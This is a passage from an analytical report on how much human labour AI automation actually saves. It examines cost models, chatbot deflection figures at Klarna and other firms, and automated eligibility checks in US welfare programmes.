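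Sharing also extends automation much further in some occupations than in others. Airport security screeners spend about 24 percent of their time on tasks that vision software could do, and systems shared within the industry would take over nearly all of that work. For zoologists, such tasks take about 13 percent of their time, and shared systems would take over less than half of them, because telling species apart involves more than 250 categories. Both occupations spend most of the working day on other tasks, which the calculation leaves out. Across the US economy, the visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4 percent of all pay.

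### What cheaper AI changes

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Li and colleagues assumed that computing prices fall by a factor of only 1.22 a year, which suggests that their 11 percent figure is already out of date.

The effect of cheaper AI on a firm's choice depends on which costs fall. Epoch's estimate covers the price of getting a given level of performance from a model, but in Li and colleagues' calculation, running the system is a minor expense. Engineers cost $2.1 million at the start and nearly $300,000 a year afterwards, and eight people label each training image. Cheaper computing does not reduce those wages. In the example of the three firms, suppose the extra $1 million for the better system is all computing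 and falls 13-fold, to $77,000. The middle firm would then choose the 91 percent system, at a total of $4.1 million. The smallest would still do without AI, because its total would be $3 million without it and at least $3.8 million with it.

General-purpose models can also reduce engineering costs. If an existing model already does a firm's task well, the firm needs no training images of its own and far fewer engineers. It pays for each use, as it would with a shared system, so for such tasks the results for shared systems are a better guide than the 11 percent. The firm still has to pay to connect the model to its records, test it and keep it working. Krass reports that Thompson calls this the "last mile problem" and considers it "a big deal".

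Even if the total cost of AI fell 13-fold, the share of work left to people would fall much less. In the two-category job, halving the part of the uncertainty that longer training can remove takes nearly six times as many training steps. Suppose the total cost of AI follows this pattern, so that each halving of the human work costs six times as much as the one before. If a firm did best by leaving 10 percent of the work to people, it would leave just under 5 percent after a year in which the price of AI fell 13-fold, and a little over 2 percent after a second such year. The firm would stop automating sooner if the system became as accurate as the staff, because it would then have no reason to buy more accuracy.

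The share of tasks left to people also shrinks slowly in a model of economies where machines learn from data. In one case of that model, from *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share eventually falls as a power law. Under one such law, it halves each time the elapsed time doubles. If people did 20 percent of tasks after one year, they would do 10 percent after two, 5 percent after four and 2.5 percent after eight.

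Falling prices therefore weaken the 11 percent figure much more than the reasoning behind it. They make more tasks worth automating and move the stopping point closer to full automation. They do not reduce the non-visual work, and the firm saves checking time only if it decides to check less.

### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

Li and colleagues count the remaining human work only as a cost, and leave out any gain in quality. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, start from quality instead. They use the O-ring model that Gans's essay also draws on, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The Scaffold's *the work that remains* credits the economist Michael Kremer with turning the lesson into a theory of production, in which the qualities of the separate tasks multiply:

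output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's 2015 argument that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a worker has 12 hours for three tasks, and each task's quality equals the hours spent on it. By hand, output is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If a machine does one task with a quality of 4, the same as the worker's, output rises to 4 × 6 × 6, or 144. The table continues the example and adds a better machine.

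| Tasks automated | Output with machines of quality 4 | Output with machines of quality 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 64 |
| One | 144 | 360 |
| Two | 192 | 1,200 |
| All three | 64 | 1,000 |

With either machine, output is highest when the worker keeps one task, because a worker with 12 hours for a single task does it better than the machine can. The firm might still automate the third task if it saved more in wages than the lost output was worth. With the better machines, that loss is 200 units, about a sixth of output.

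The example also shows why a firm may need to automate several tasks at once. Suppose each machine of quality 10 costs as much as 400 units of output. Automating one task adds 296 units, so it isn't worthwhile. Automating two adds 1,136 units and costs 800. A manager who considered each machine separately would buy neither. Gans and Goldfarb find that this kind of all-or-nothing choice can arise even when machines improve smoothly.

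Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation. In the example, a thirteenth hour of work would add about 17 units before automation, and 100 once the better machines do two of the tasks. The worker's time is therefore more valuable, but how much of the gain the worker receives depends on the labour market. They conclude that measures of AI exposure that add up the risk task by task will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

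The argument depends on the extra time improving the work. It suits the lawyer in Gans's essay, who can spend the hours saved on routine documents on a client's strategy. A clerk recording a change of address is a much weaker fit, because the record is no more correct after an hour than after five minutes. The worker's hours are also fixed in the model. But an employer who sees no benefit in higher quality can cut the hours instead, and the remaining work is then just a cost, as in Li and colleagues' model.

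### When one human step breaks a chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies the order in which people do the steps of a job. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the final result. Such a run of steps is a "chain". For example, a data scientist might have AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then check only the draft.

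The expected human time for a chain is

time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

Here t is the time a person needs to give the instructions and check the final result, and each q is the chance that the AI gets a step right. If the result is wrong, the person runs the whole chain again.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take 30 minutes by hand, for a total of 150 minutes. An AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and a person spends ten minutes instructing it and checking its work each time it runs a chain of steps. If the AI does all five steps, the job takes about 13 minutes of human time, counting retries. If a person has to do the third step, the AI runs two shorter chains, and the job takes 11 + 30 + 11, or 52 minutes. The AI then does 80 percent of the steps and saves 65 percent of the time. Automating the third step too would save another 39 minutes, more than the 30 the step takes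 by hand, because the person would have one chain to instruct and check instead of two.

The position of the human steps matters too. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, AI can reliably do five of a job's ten steps. Each step takes a person five units of time by hand, or one unit to check if AI does it. If the AI steps alternate with the human ones, the job takes 30 units of human time. If the five AI steps come one after another, it takes 26, because a person checks them all at once.

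A firm may even do best by giving AI a step that a person does better. If the AI gets the third step of the five-step job right only 30 percent of the time, that step alone would need about 33 minutes of instructing and checking, compared with 30 minutes by hand. But a single AI chain through all five steps takes 41 minutes, compared with 52 if a person does the third step.

Steady progress can therefore lead to a sudden reorganisation. As long as the AI's success rate on the third step is below about 24 percent, improving it makes no difference, because a person does the step anyway. Above that rate the firm should drop the manual step, and every further improvement reduces the human time. The job takes 52 minutes of human time under either arrangement at the threshold, 41 minutes at a success rate of 30 percent, 25 minutes at 50 percent and 13 minutes at 95 percent. Crossing the threshold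 suddenly changes who does the third step and how quickly the human time falls as the AI improves, but the time itself does not jump.

These figures assume that a check takes ten minutes however many steps it covers, which seems optimistic because someone reading a report has more to verify if the AI also chose the data and ran the analysis. If checking the result of all five steps took 40 minutes, the long chain would save almost nothing compared with keeping a person in the middle. The formula also assumes that the checker notices every failure and that failures are independent.

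Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chains in about 18,000 tasks from 872 US occupations. They used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to identify the tasks people do with AI, and asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to put each occupation's tasks in their likely order. The AI tasks formed runs of 1.45 tasks on average, longer than the runs in 1,000 random reorderings. The researchers also compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were about five percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the one just before, and about four points more likely if they used it for the one just after. Using AI for a task two places away made no difference.

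Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, people used AI for fewer tasks when the suitable ones were scattered. This result was clear under a broad definition of suitable tasks but not under a strict one. A later version of the paper adds business processes whose order practitioners had written down. AI tasks cluster there too, so the clustering is unlikely to come only from how a language model sorts tasks.

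This evidence supports the idea that neighbouring steps matter, but it reveals little about how much labour chains save. An average run of 1.45 tasks means that most runs contain a single task. Neighbouring tasks also often need the same documents and skills, so a worker who has opened Claude for one may carry on with the next. In the model, chains save labour because the worker skips checking the result between tasks, and the records do not show whether workers skipped that check. Demirer and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

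### Where the models disagree

The models can give very different values for automating the same step of the five-step job. Suppose the job's manager must decide how much to pay to automate the third step, the last one a person does. Under Li and colleagues' reasoning, applied to that step alone, automation is worth the 30 minutes the step takes. In the chain model it is worth 39 minutes, because it also removes a check. In the O-ring model its value may be negative, if a person with time to spare does the step well enough to improve the whole result.

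All three answers can be right for different work. If the third step is copying figures from one system to another, extra care adds little, and the manager should count the 30 minutes and the check. If the step is deciding whether a client should go to court, the hours saved elsewhere may be best spent on that decision. The manager therefore needs to know both how long the step takes and whether spending longer on it improves the results.

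The models also differ in how human work shrinks. In Li and colleagues' model, a firm buys a little more accuracy when accuracy gets cheaper, so hours fall gradually once the firm has a system. In the chain model, hours may barely change for years and then fall quickly. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* finds a similar pattern for a different reason. What workers learn from one task often helps them with another, so they keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way adds little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds more.

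Gradual advances in AI can change work suddenly. Krass describes research by Thompson's group on more than 3,000 text-based tasks, which found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once and seldom leaps from failure to success on a few. Gradual progress has a large effect on work that requires many steps in a row. When the success rate on each of five steps rises from 80 to 95 percent, the chance of getting all five right rises from 33 to 77 percent.

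An organisation's own records can help show which model fits. A gradual fall in hours per case would fit Li and colleagues' account. Steady hours with fewer mistakes or better service would fit the O-ring model, and a sharp fall in hours soon after the organisation removed a manual step would point to chains. Steady hours alone would not be enough to identify a model, because they could equally mean that the exceptions had become harder or that staff were spending the saved time on checking.

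## Customer service: chatbots and the calls that still reach people

In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that a chatbot was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that Klarna had needed about 3,000 outsourced agents on average before the launch, and that the chatbot had reduced that by the equivalent of 700. On those numbers, automating 67 percent of the chats saved about 23 percent of the labour.

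Part of the gap probably comes from harder chats going to people. But if all 3,000 agents had only handled chats, the chats left to people would have had to be more than six times as long as the ones the chatbot took. Agents may also have answered calls and emails, which the two-thirds figure leaves out. If chat took up only half their time, the remaining chats would have had to be 2.3 times as long. Nobody outside Klarna can tell how much each cause contributed without knowing how agents divided their time.

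### Klarna's chatbot from 2024 to 2026

Klarna launched the chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's models, in February 2024. OpenAI's promotional page *Klarna* lists the first month's results: 2.3 million conversations, a 25 percent drop in repeat inquiries, and customers resolving their requests in under two minutes instead of 11.

The 11 minutes makes sense as the time a customer spent in each chat, since agents handle several chats at once. It cannot be the staff time each chat used to take, because 2.3 million chats at 11 minutes each would come to about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of the 700 agents. If agents work 150 hours a month, the claim of 700 agents implies that each conversation saved less than three minutes of staff time.

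In May 2025 Siemiatkowski appeared to change course. In a Bloomberg interview, published in The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna had recruited two agents, who worked remotely at hours they chose. Siemiatkowski hoped that people like them would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna still hired through suppliers fifteen months after the launch.

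Many headlines described this as a retreat from AI. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes a Klarna spokesperson who disagreed and called the company "very much still AI-first". A week later, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz in *Klarna CEO* (2025) that the chatbot was getting more work. He said it was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people, and could now explain to customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service.

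These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In 2024 Klarna equated one agent with about 3,300 conversations a month, and in 2025 with about 1,600 errands. The chatbot's monthly total fell by 43 percent while the number of agents it supposedly replaced rose by 14 percent. The chatbot may have been doing longer and harder work, as Siemiatkowski said. Klarna may also have counted several conversations about one problem as a single errand, or many customers may have tried the chatbot out of curiosity in its first month. The staff equivalents are estimates of work, so they are weaker evidence than a count of agents.

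The estimate then almost stopped growing. It was 853 agents in November 2025, when Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that the chatbot had saved Klarna $60 million, and 850 in February 2026, according to Charter. By then Siemiatkowski was describing human service as a "VIP treatment". AI would answer the simplest requests and help human agents with the rest, and Klarna was recruiting some of those agents from its most enthusiastic customers. He told a podcast that satisfaction with these recruits was "through the roof" (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). On 17 November 2026 Klarna gave a small group of users another AI assistant, for shopping, bookings and returns (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*, 2026). It could take over some routine requests that now go to customer service, but it is too new to have results.

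Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from 5,527 people in December 2022 to 3,422 two years later. These figures exclude the 700 agents, who worked for suppliers. Siemiatkowski says none of these agents lost their jobs, because the suppliers moved them to other clients. But Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had lost service staff with valuable knowledge of the company.

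### What Klarna spends on service

These claims can be checked against Klarna's accounts, although those combine customer service with other operations. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the company's share prospectus, which Fintech Takes (2025) analysed, and later figures come from Klarna (2026).

| Period | Cost of customer service and operations | Agents the chatbot replaced, in Klarna's estimate |
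|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | No chatbot yet |
| 2023 | $240 million | No chatbot yet |
| 2024 | $203 million | 700 |
| First half of 2025 | $102 million | 800 |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million | 850 |

Costs fell by $47 million in the year before the launch and by $37 million in the launch year. Klarna was therefore already spending less for other reasons, which may also explain some of the later reduction. Costs have since risen, according to Klarna (2025), from $44 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, the quarter for which the company advertised its $60 million saving.

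Both can be true because Klarna measures the saving against a forecast. Siemiatkowski explained an earlier estimate of $40 million as the difference between what the company had budgeted for its suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. A growing company can save money by that measure every year even as its spending rises.

In the third quarter of 2025, Klarna's service costs were 20 percent higher than a year earlier, but it had 32 percent more active users, so the cost per user had fallen by about 9 percent. In the second quarter of 2026, costs were 14 percent higher than a year earlier, while Klarna (2026) reported 8 percent more active consumers and 18 percent more purchases by value. Service therefore cost about 5 percent more per consumer, but about 4 percent less per dollar of purchases. Higher pay for better agents could explain some of the increase in costs, so the hours of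 human work may have risen less. Still, the accounts show no sign that the chatbot kept reducing the cost of service after its first year.

### A contact answered and a problem solved

A chatbot's reported success rate is often its deflection rate (also called containment), the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. This differs from the resolution rate, the share of customers whose problem the company has solved. The technology chief of the Danish bank Lunar told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, that 80 percent of customer sessions end without escalation to a person. That deflection rate includes customers who got their answer and any who closed the chat in frustration.

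An invented example shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose 100 customers each open a chat about one problem.

- The chatbot solves the problem for 50 of them.
- It passes 20 to a person.
- Another 15 give up and never come back.
- The last 15 also leave without an answer, but they phone the next day and reach a person.

Of 100 chat sessions, 80 ended without a person, so the company reports that it has automated 80 percent of its chats, but it solved only half of the problems automatically. Its staff deal with 35 customers, including 15 who phone and are counted in another department's figures. If those 15 opened a second chat instead, there would be 115 sessions and the deflection rate would be 70 percent. The rate would be lower, even with the same customers and problems, because the chat records would include the repeat contacts.

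A chatbot can also attract questions that customers wouldn't have waited in a queue to ask. Siemiatkowski says many customers used to contact Klarna just to find out whether they had paid. If answers become instant, people may ask more often. These extra chats raise the share of inquiries the chatbot handles without saving any staff time.

A customer whose problem remains will often try again, so Klarna's 25 percent drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence that its chatbot solves problems than the chatbot's two-thirds share of chats. The evidence would be stronger if Klarna had also published the number of repeat inquiries before and after, and said whether it counted customers who gave up on the chat and telephoned. Customers who give up altogether also lower the number of repeat inquiries, even though their problems remain. To find them, a company has to contact a sample of customers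 a week later and ask whether the problem is solved.

Satisfaction scores are also a weak basis for comparing chatbots with people, because the chatbots get the easier questions. Klarna reports that customers are as satisfied with its chatbot as with human agents. Lunar reports that 70 percent of sessions without a person get the top rating, a higher share than when people answered everything. An analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive (2025) describes Klarna's chatbot as taking the "high-volume, low-complexity requests". If people get the difficult questions and still earn the same score, they may be doing the better job. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried Klarna's chatbot in 2024 and found that it repeated the company's documentation and quickly passed him on. He praised it for making nothing up, but called it "a filter to get to customer support".

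This sorting should also make the average chat with a human agent longer, for the reason given in the section on harder remaining cases. Suppose easy chats take eight minutes, difficult ones take 17, and two thirds are easy. The average is then 11 minutes. If the chatbot takes all the easy chats, the average for human agents rises to 17 minutes, even though no individual chat takes longer. In May 2025, Klarna still gave 11 minutes as the time for a chat with a human agent, the same figure as at the launch. That is probably the old average for all chats. If so, it doesn't measure how long agents now spend on the chats they still get.

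Managers who don't expect this change may conclude that their staff have become less productive. Targets that were reasonable for a mixture of simple and difficult calls become much harder to meet, and agents lose the short, easy calls that used to give them a break. CX Foundation (2026) also criticizes deflection targets, saying they damage customers' experience when increasing deflection becomes the company's strategy.

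### Two companies that cut service jobs

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the mistake of cutting jobs based on a figure for how many calls a bot had kept from reaching staff. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot". According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union collected information from members who answered the phones. It disputed the bank's figure and took a complaint to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

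Commonwealth Bank withdrew its plan to cut 45 call centre jobs in August. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the *Australian Financial Review*, reports that the bank had to concede that calls were rising, and that managers had been using overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to keep up. The bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs. It let the staff stay, move to another role or leave with a payout.

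Even a real reduction of 2,000 calls a week would probably not have justified the cuts. Forty-five full-time employees on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each call saved. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, the work of nine people. If it takes 20 minutes, including notes and the wait for the next call, they need 18 people. Some of the 45 may have been part-time or had other duties, but the gap is wide. The bot's role was also limited. It sorted incoming calls, according to *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025), and a sorted call often still needs a person to answer it.

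Salesforce, an American company that sells customer-management software, reports a much larger reduction. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that AI agents had allowed the company to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of these support workers into other areas, such as sales and professional services, and was no longer filling every support vacancy.

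A drop in headcount is better evidence than an estimate of equivalent staff, because it means the company pays fewer people to do the work. But Salesforce sells the AI agents it credits with the reduction, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the result. The figure covers one department at one time. People who moved from support to professional services may still solve customers' problems under another job title, and customers may solve more problems themselves. Salesforce would have to publish support hours per customer over several years, and the share of problems it solved, to show that the saving is real and lasting.

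### Helping agents with the calls that remain

AI can also save labour by helping the people who answer calls. Klarna had given its agents an AI assistant before the chatbot went live, so the chatbot's saving of 700 agents came on top of any labour the assistant had already saved.

The best evidence on this kind of help comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. The company introduced an assistant that read each conversation and suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the economists could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

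Agents solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average with the assistant. The gain was much larger for beginners. A 2023 version of the paper put it at 34 percent for novice and low-skilled agents, compared with 14 percent on average. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

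This measure is much closer to labour saved than a deflection rate is, because it counts problems solved per hour of human work. If Klarna's remaining 2,300 agents had become 15 percent more productive, Klarna would have needed only 2,000 of them for the same work.

The agents in the study handled a normal mix of problems, however, so the gain may differ at a company whose chatbot takes the simple ones. Such a company will probably give the difficult calls to experienced staff, and the experienced agents in the study gained least from the assistant. The assistant helped most, though, with moderately rare problems, which agents seldom see but which had come up often enough for the software to learn from. Many of the calls that get past a chatbot are likely to involve such problems. The assistant might also make up for some of the practice that new agents lose when a chatbot takes the easy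 calls.

Some difficult cases take a long time because of the software agents have to use. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, an adviser who wanted to give a customer a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes. The adviser now types a request to an AI tool. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that such tools cut the time per case by 64 percent. A similar cut in the time per exception would more than halve the example office's monthly hours. However, L'Oréal reported this figure about its own project, and an office whose clerks spend most of their time on judgement would save less.

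### Getting past the chatbot

Customers with unusual problems do some of the call sorting that staff used to do. They explain the problem to the chatbot, read an answer that doesn't apply, rephrase the question and finally ask for a person, and may then have to explain everything again. This is a form of burden shifting, and the company doesn't count the customers' time in its accounts.

Klarna's figures allow a rough estimate of the time customers lose and save. If 1.3 million errands a month are two thirds of the total, another 650,000 go to people. If each of those customers first spends two minutes with the chatbot, they lose about 22,000 hours a month, as much time as 144 full-time agents work. The other customers finish in two minutes instead of 11, which saves them 195,000 hours a month if the chatbot really solved their problems. Customers as a group are therefore probably better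 off, even though those with unusual problems wait longer than before.

One customer can lose much more than a few minutes. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer. Ivanova reports that the airline had to pay back $880, but only after the customer pursued the claim.

Some governments now require companies that use chatbots to let customers reach a person. In the European Union, Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as online. Since June 2026 it has given consumers the right to ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot or a similar tool. The right applies before the customer signs the contract, and afterwards only in justified cases, so it offers less to someone who has a problem with an existing account.

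Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, forbids large companies and suppliers of basic services from relying on automated answers alone, and lets callers ask for a person. Companies must also answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes on average. Parliament passed the law in December 2025 and gave companies until late December 2026 to adapt. In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027.

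Rules about waiting times limit how much a chatbot can reduce staff, because someone has to be free when a call arrives. Suppose a company gets 60 calls an hour that take ten minutes each. Those calls would keep ten agents constantly busy, but under the standard queueing formula for call centres, the company needs 15 to answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes. If a chatbot takes 40 of the 60 calls, the company needs seven agents to meet the same target. If the remaining 20 calls are harder and take 15 minutes each, it needs nine, so automating 67 percent of the calls reduces the staff by 40 percent. The nine agents would spend 44 percent of their time waiting for calls. In a large call centre that share is much smaller, because calls arrive more evenly when there are many of them.

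## Public benefits: automatic eligibility checks and the people they cannot clear

Someone who claims a public benefit usually has only one office to deal with, while a customer failed by a company's chatbot can often phone instead or go to a competitor. The benefits office can also close the claim if a document doesn't arrive by the deadline.

Such closures can make automation look more efficient than it is. Suppose the example office's software still finishes 80 of the 100 monthly applications, but the office now writes to the other 20 applicants for more papers and closes the files of the eight who don't reply. The clerks have 12 exceptions instead of 20, and the monthly total falls from 73 hours to 49, but the office hasn't found out whether those eight people qualified.

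Researchers call the effort of claiming a benefit "administrative burden". In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) describe this burden as including finding out about a benefit, filling in forms, collecting documents, travelling to interviews and coping with stigma. Giving claimants extra paperwork shifts more of the burden onto them.

Some economists argue that a certain amount of burden is useful, because the people who need help least will give up first. Others reply that the people in greatest need may find the paperwork hardest. Wu and Meyer found evidence for both views in Indiana.

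### Indiana: from caseworkers to call centres

Before 2007, each caseworker in Indiana's county welfare offices had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. The offices handled Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), SNAP (help with buying food) and TANF (cash for poor families with children). People in all three programmes have to prove periodically that they still qualify.

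In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to move this work to online forms and call centres. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the call centres. State employees still made the final decisions, but software put the tasks from each case into a queue for the next free worker. Claimants spoke to someone different every time they called and no longer had one person who knew their whole file.

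The consequences of mistakes also became more serious. Staff often treated an error on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices that threatened to end a family's benefits didn't identify the error. Claimants had to send in documents again if the state held them only on paper. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents, according to figures Wu and Meyer take from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks.

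IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system performed poorly, and ended the contract that December. The partial rollout let Wu and Meyer compare counties with and without the system, but a direct comparison would have been misleading because the automated counties were poorer and more rural. A recession was also increasing demand for food assistance across the state, so comparing each county with its own past would have been misleading too.

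They therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the other counties from the change in the automated ones. If enrolment rose 10 percent in the other counties and fell 5 percent in the automated ones, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 15 points. In simplified form, their equation is

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + population controls

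The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the month effect for changes that affect all of them at once, such as a recession. "Automated" is 1 once a county has the new system and 0 otherwise, so β measures the system's effect. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is plausible because their SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel for 18 years.

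| Programme | Usual time between eligibility checks | Effect on enrolment after one year | Average effect over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | −24 percent | −19 percent |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | −15 percent | −10 percent |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4 percent | −3 percent |

The programmes that checked people most often lost the largest share of their recipients. This could have been because TANF families were poorer and found the paperwork harder, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been in all three programmes before the change. Over three years, their TANF enrolment fell by 11.5 percent and their SNAP enrolment by 4.2 percent, while their Medicaid enrolment hardly changed. These were the same people, so the difference probably came from the programmes' procedures.

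Repeated checks can remove many eligible people even when each check works fairly well. If 5 percent of eligible people fail each check because of paperwork, a programme that checks every 12 months loses about 10 percent of them over two years, and one that checks every six months loses about 19 percent.

The burden also seems to have affected applicants and existing recipients differently. New SNAP recipients in the automated counties had incomes 8.9 percent lower than would otherwise have been expected, which suggests that better-off people were giving up before they enrolled. But those who left SNAP also had lower incomes, by 7.9 percent, and were more likely to be disabled, which suggests that the burden was pushing out needier people who already had benefits.

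Enrolment is an imperfect measure of harm, because some people who left may no longer have qualified. The Medicaid estimate is less certain than the other two and loses statistical significance when Wu and Meyer account for similarities between neighbouring counties. Still, four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties remained 2 percent lower than in the others. Wu and Meyer do not report staff hours, so their results cannot show whether Indiana saved any labour.

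### Arkansas: data matching clears most people, and few of the rest report

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to make Medicaid conditional on work, beginning with people aged 30 to 49. They had to work, study, volunteer or look for work for 80 hours a month unless they were exempt, for example because they had a disability or were caring for a child. To spare most people the paperwork, the state searched its existing records for those who already met the rule or were exempt. Everyone else had to report online every month, and anyone who missed three months lost coverage for the rest of the year.

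In July 2018 the state excused 30,228 people from reporting and required 13,566 to report, according to Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Eligible Arkansas Medicaid Beneficiaries Still Struggling to Meet Rigid Work Requirements*. That is a case share of 31 percent. By February 2019 the rule also covered younger and slightly better-off adults, more of whom had jobs that the state could find in its records. Rudowitz, Musumeci and Hall (2019), in *February State Data for Medicaid Work Requirements in Arkansas*, give the figures for that month:

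| Group in February 2019 | People |
|---|---|
| Subject to the work requirement | 116,229 |
| Excused from reporting, mostly through data matching | 101,115 |
| Required to report | 15,114 |
| Reported 80 hours of qualifying activities | 1,741 |
| Did not report 80 hours | 13,373 |

The state had excused 87 percent of people from reporting, but 88 percent of the rest failed to report successfully, and nearly all of those who failed reported nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the people who satisfied the rule that month did so by reporting their activities, so the reporting system was almost useless for finding people who qualified.

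The rule applied to 73,266 people in its peak month of 2018. Over that year, 18,164 people lost coverage, equal to about a quarter of that peak.

To find out who these people were, Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed 5,955 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states by telephone, about half before the rule and half in late 2018. Their design adds a comparison to the one in the Indiana study. They measured how coverage changed among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, subtracted the change among Arkansans of other ages, and then subtracted the same difference in the other states. This removes the effects of anything that happened to all Arkansans or to everyone in that age group.

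The rule reduced Medicaid and related coverage by an estimated 13.2 percentage points, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 23 points. The share of people without insurance rose by 7.1 points. The survey showed no sign that more people worked, but it was too small to rule out a moderate change.

Nearly 97 percent of the 30-to-49 group already met the rule or should have been exempt before it took effect. The share may be lower among those who lost coverage, since people who didn't qualify were probably more likely to lose it. Sommers and colleagues estimate that Arkansas had 140,000 low-income adults in the age group, and 3.9 percent of them, or about 5,500 people, did not meet the rule in 2018. Even if all of them had lost Medicaid, about 12,700 of the 18,164 people who lost it would have qualified. This is a rough lower estimate, and the real number could be somewhat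 lower still, because people move in and out of work and the survey relied on self-reports.

Much of the failure to report happened before people reached the form. A third of the people in the age group with Medicaid or related coverage had heard nothing about the rule. Among people whom the state had told to report, only about half did so regularly. The most common reason people gave for not reporting was that they thought they didn't meet the requirement. Only 22 people gave this reason, but all of them did meet it, judging by their other answers. Others had no internet access, and the state did not accept reports by phone until mid-December.

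A federal judge halted the policy in March 2019. A follow-up study, *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, found that most of the coverage losses had reversed by the end of that year and that employment had still not increased. Among people aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, 56 percent had delayed medical care because of cost and 50 percent had serious trouble paying medical debts. Both problems were significantly less common among people who had kept Medicaid all year. A comparison of staff hours before and after the data matching would not measure these problems.

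### California: more staff and a longer queue

In California, unlike in Arkansas, the office remained responsible for the cases that software could not finish. When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, the state's Employment Development Department received far more unemployment claims than it could process. The governor appointed a team to investigate, led by Yolanda Richardson, a member of his cabinet, and Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America.

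*Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020) reports that the department received an average of 60,368 online claims a day in one week of August. Software processed about 60 percent of them and sent the remaining 24,147 a day to staff, who had never managed more than 2,400 in a day. How fast the queue grew therefore depended on how many claims staff could finish.

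| Share processed automatically | Claims sent to staff each day | Daily growth of the queue if staff finish 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent (August 2020) | 24,147 | 21,700 |
| 91 percent | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| 94 percent | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 96 percent | 2,400 | None |

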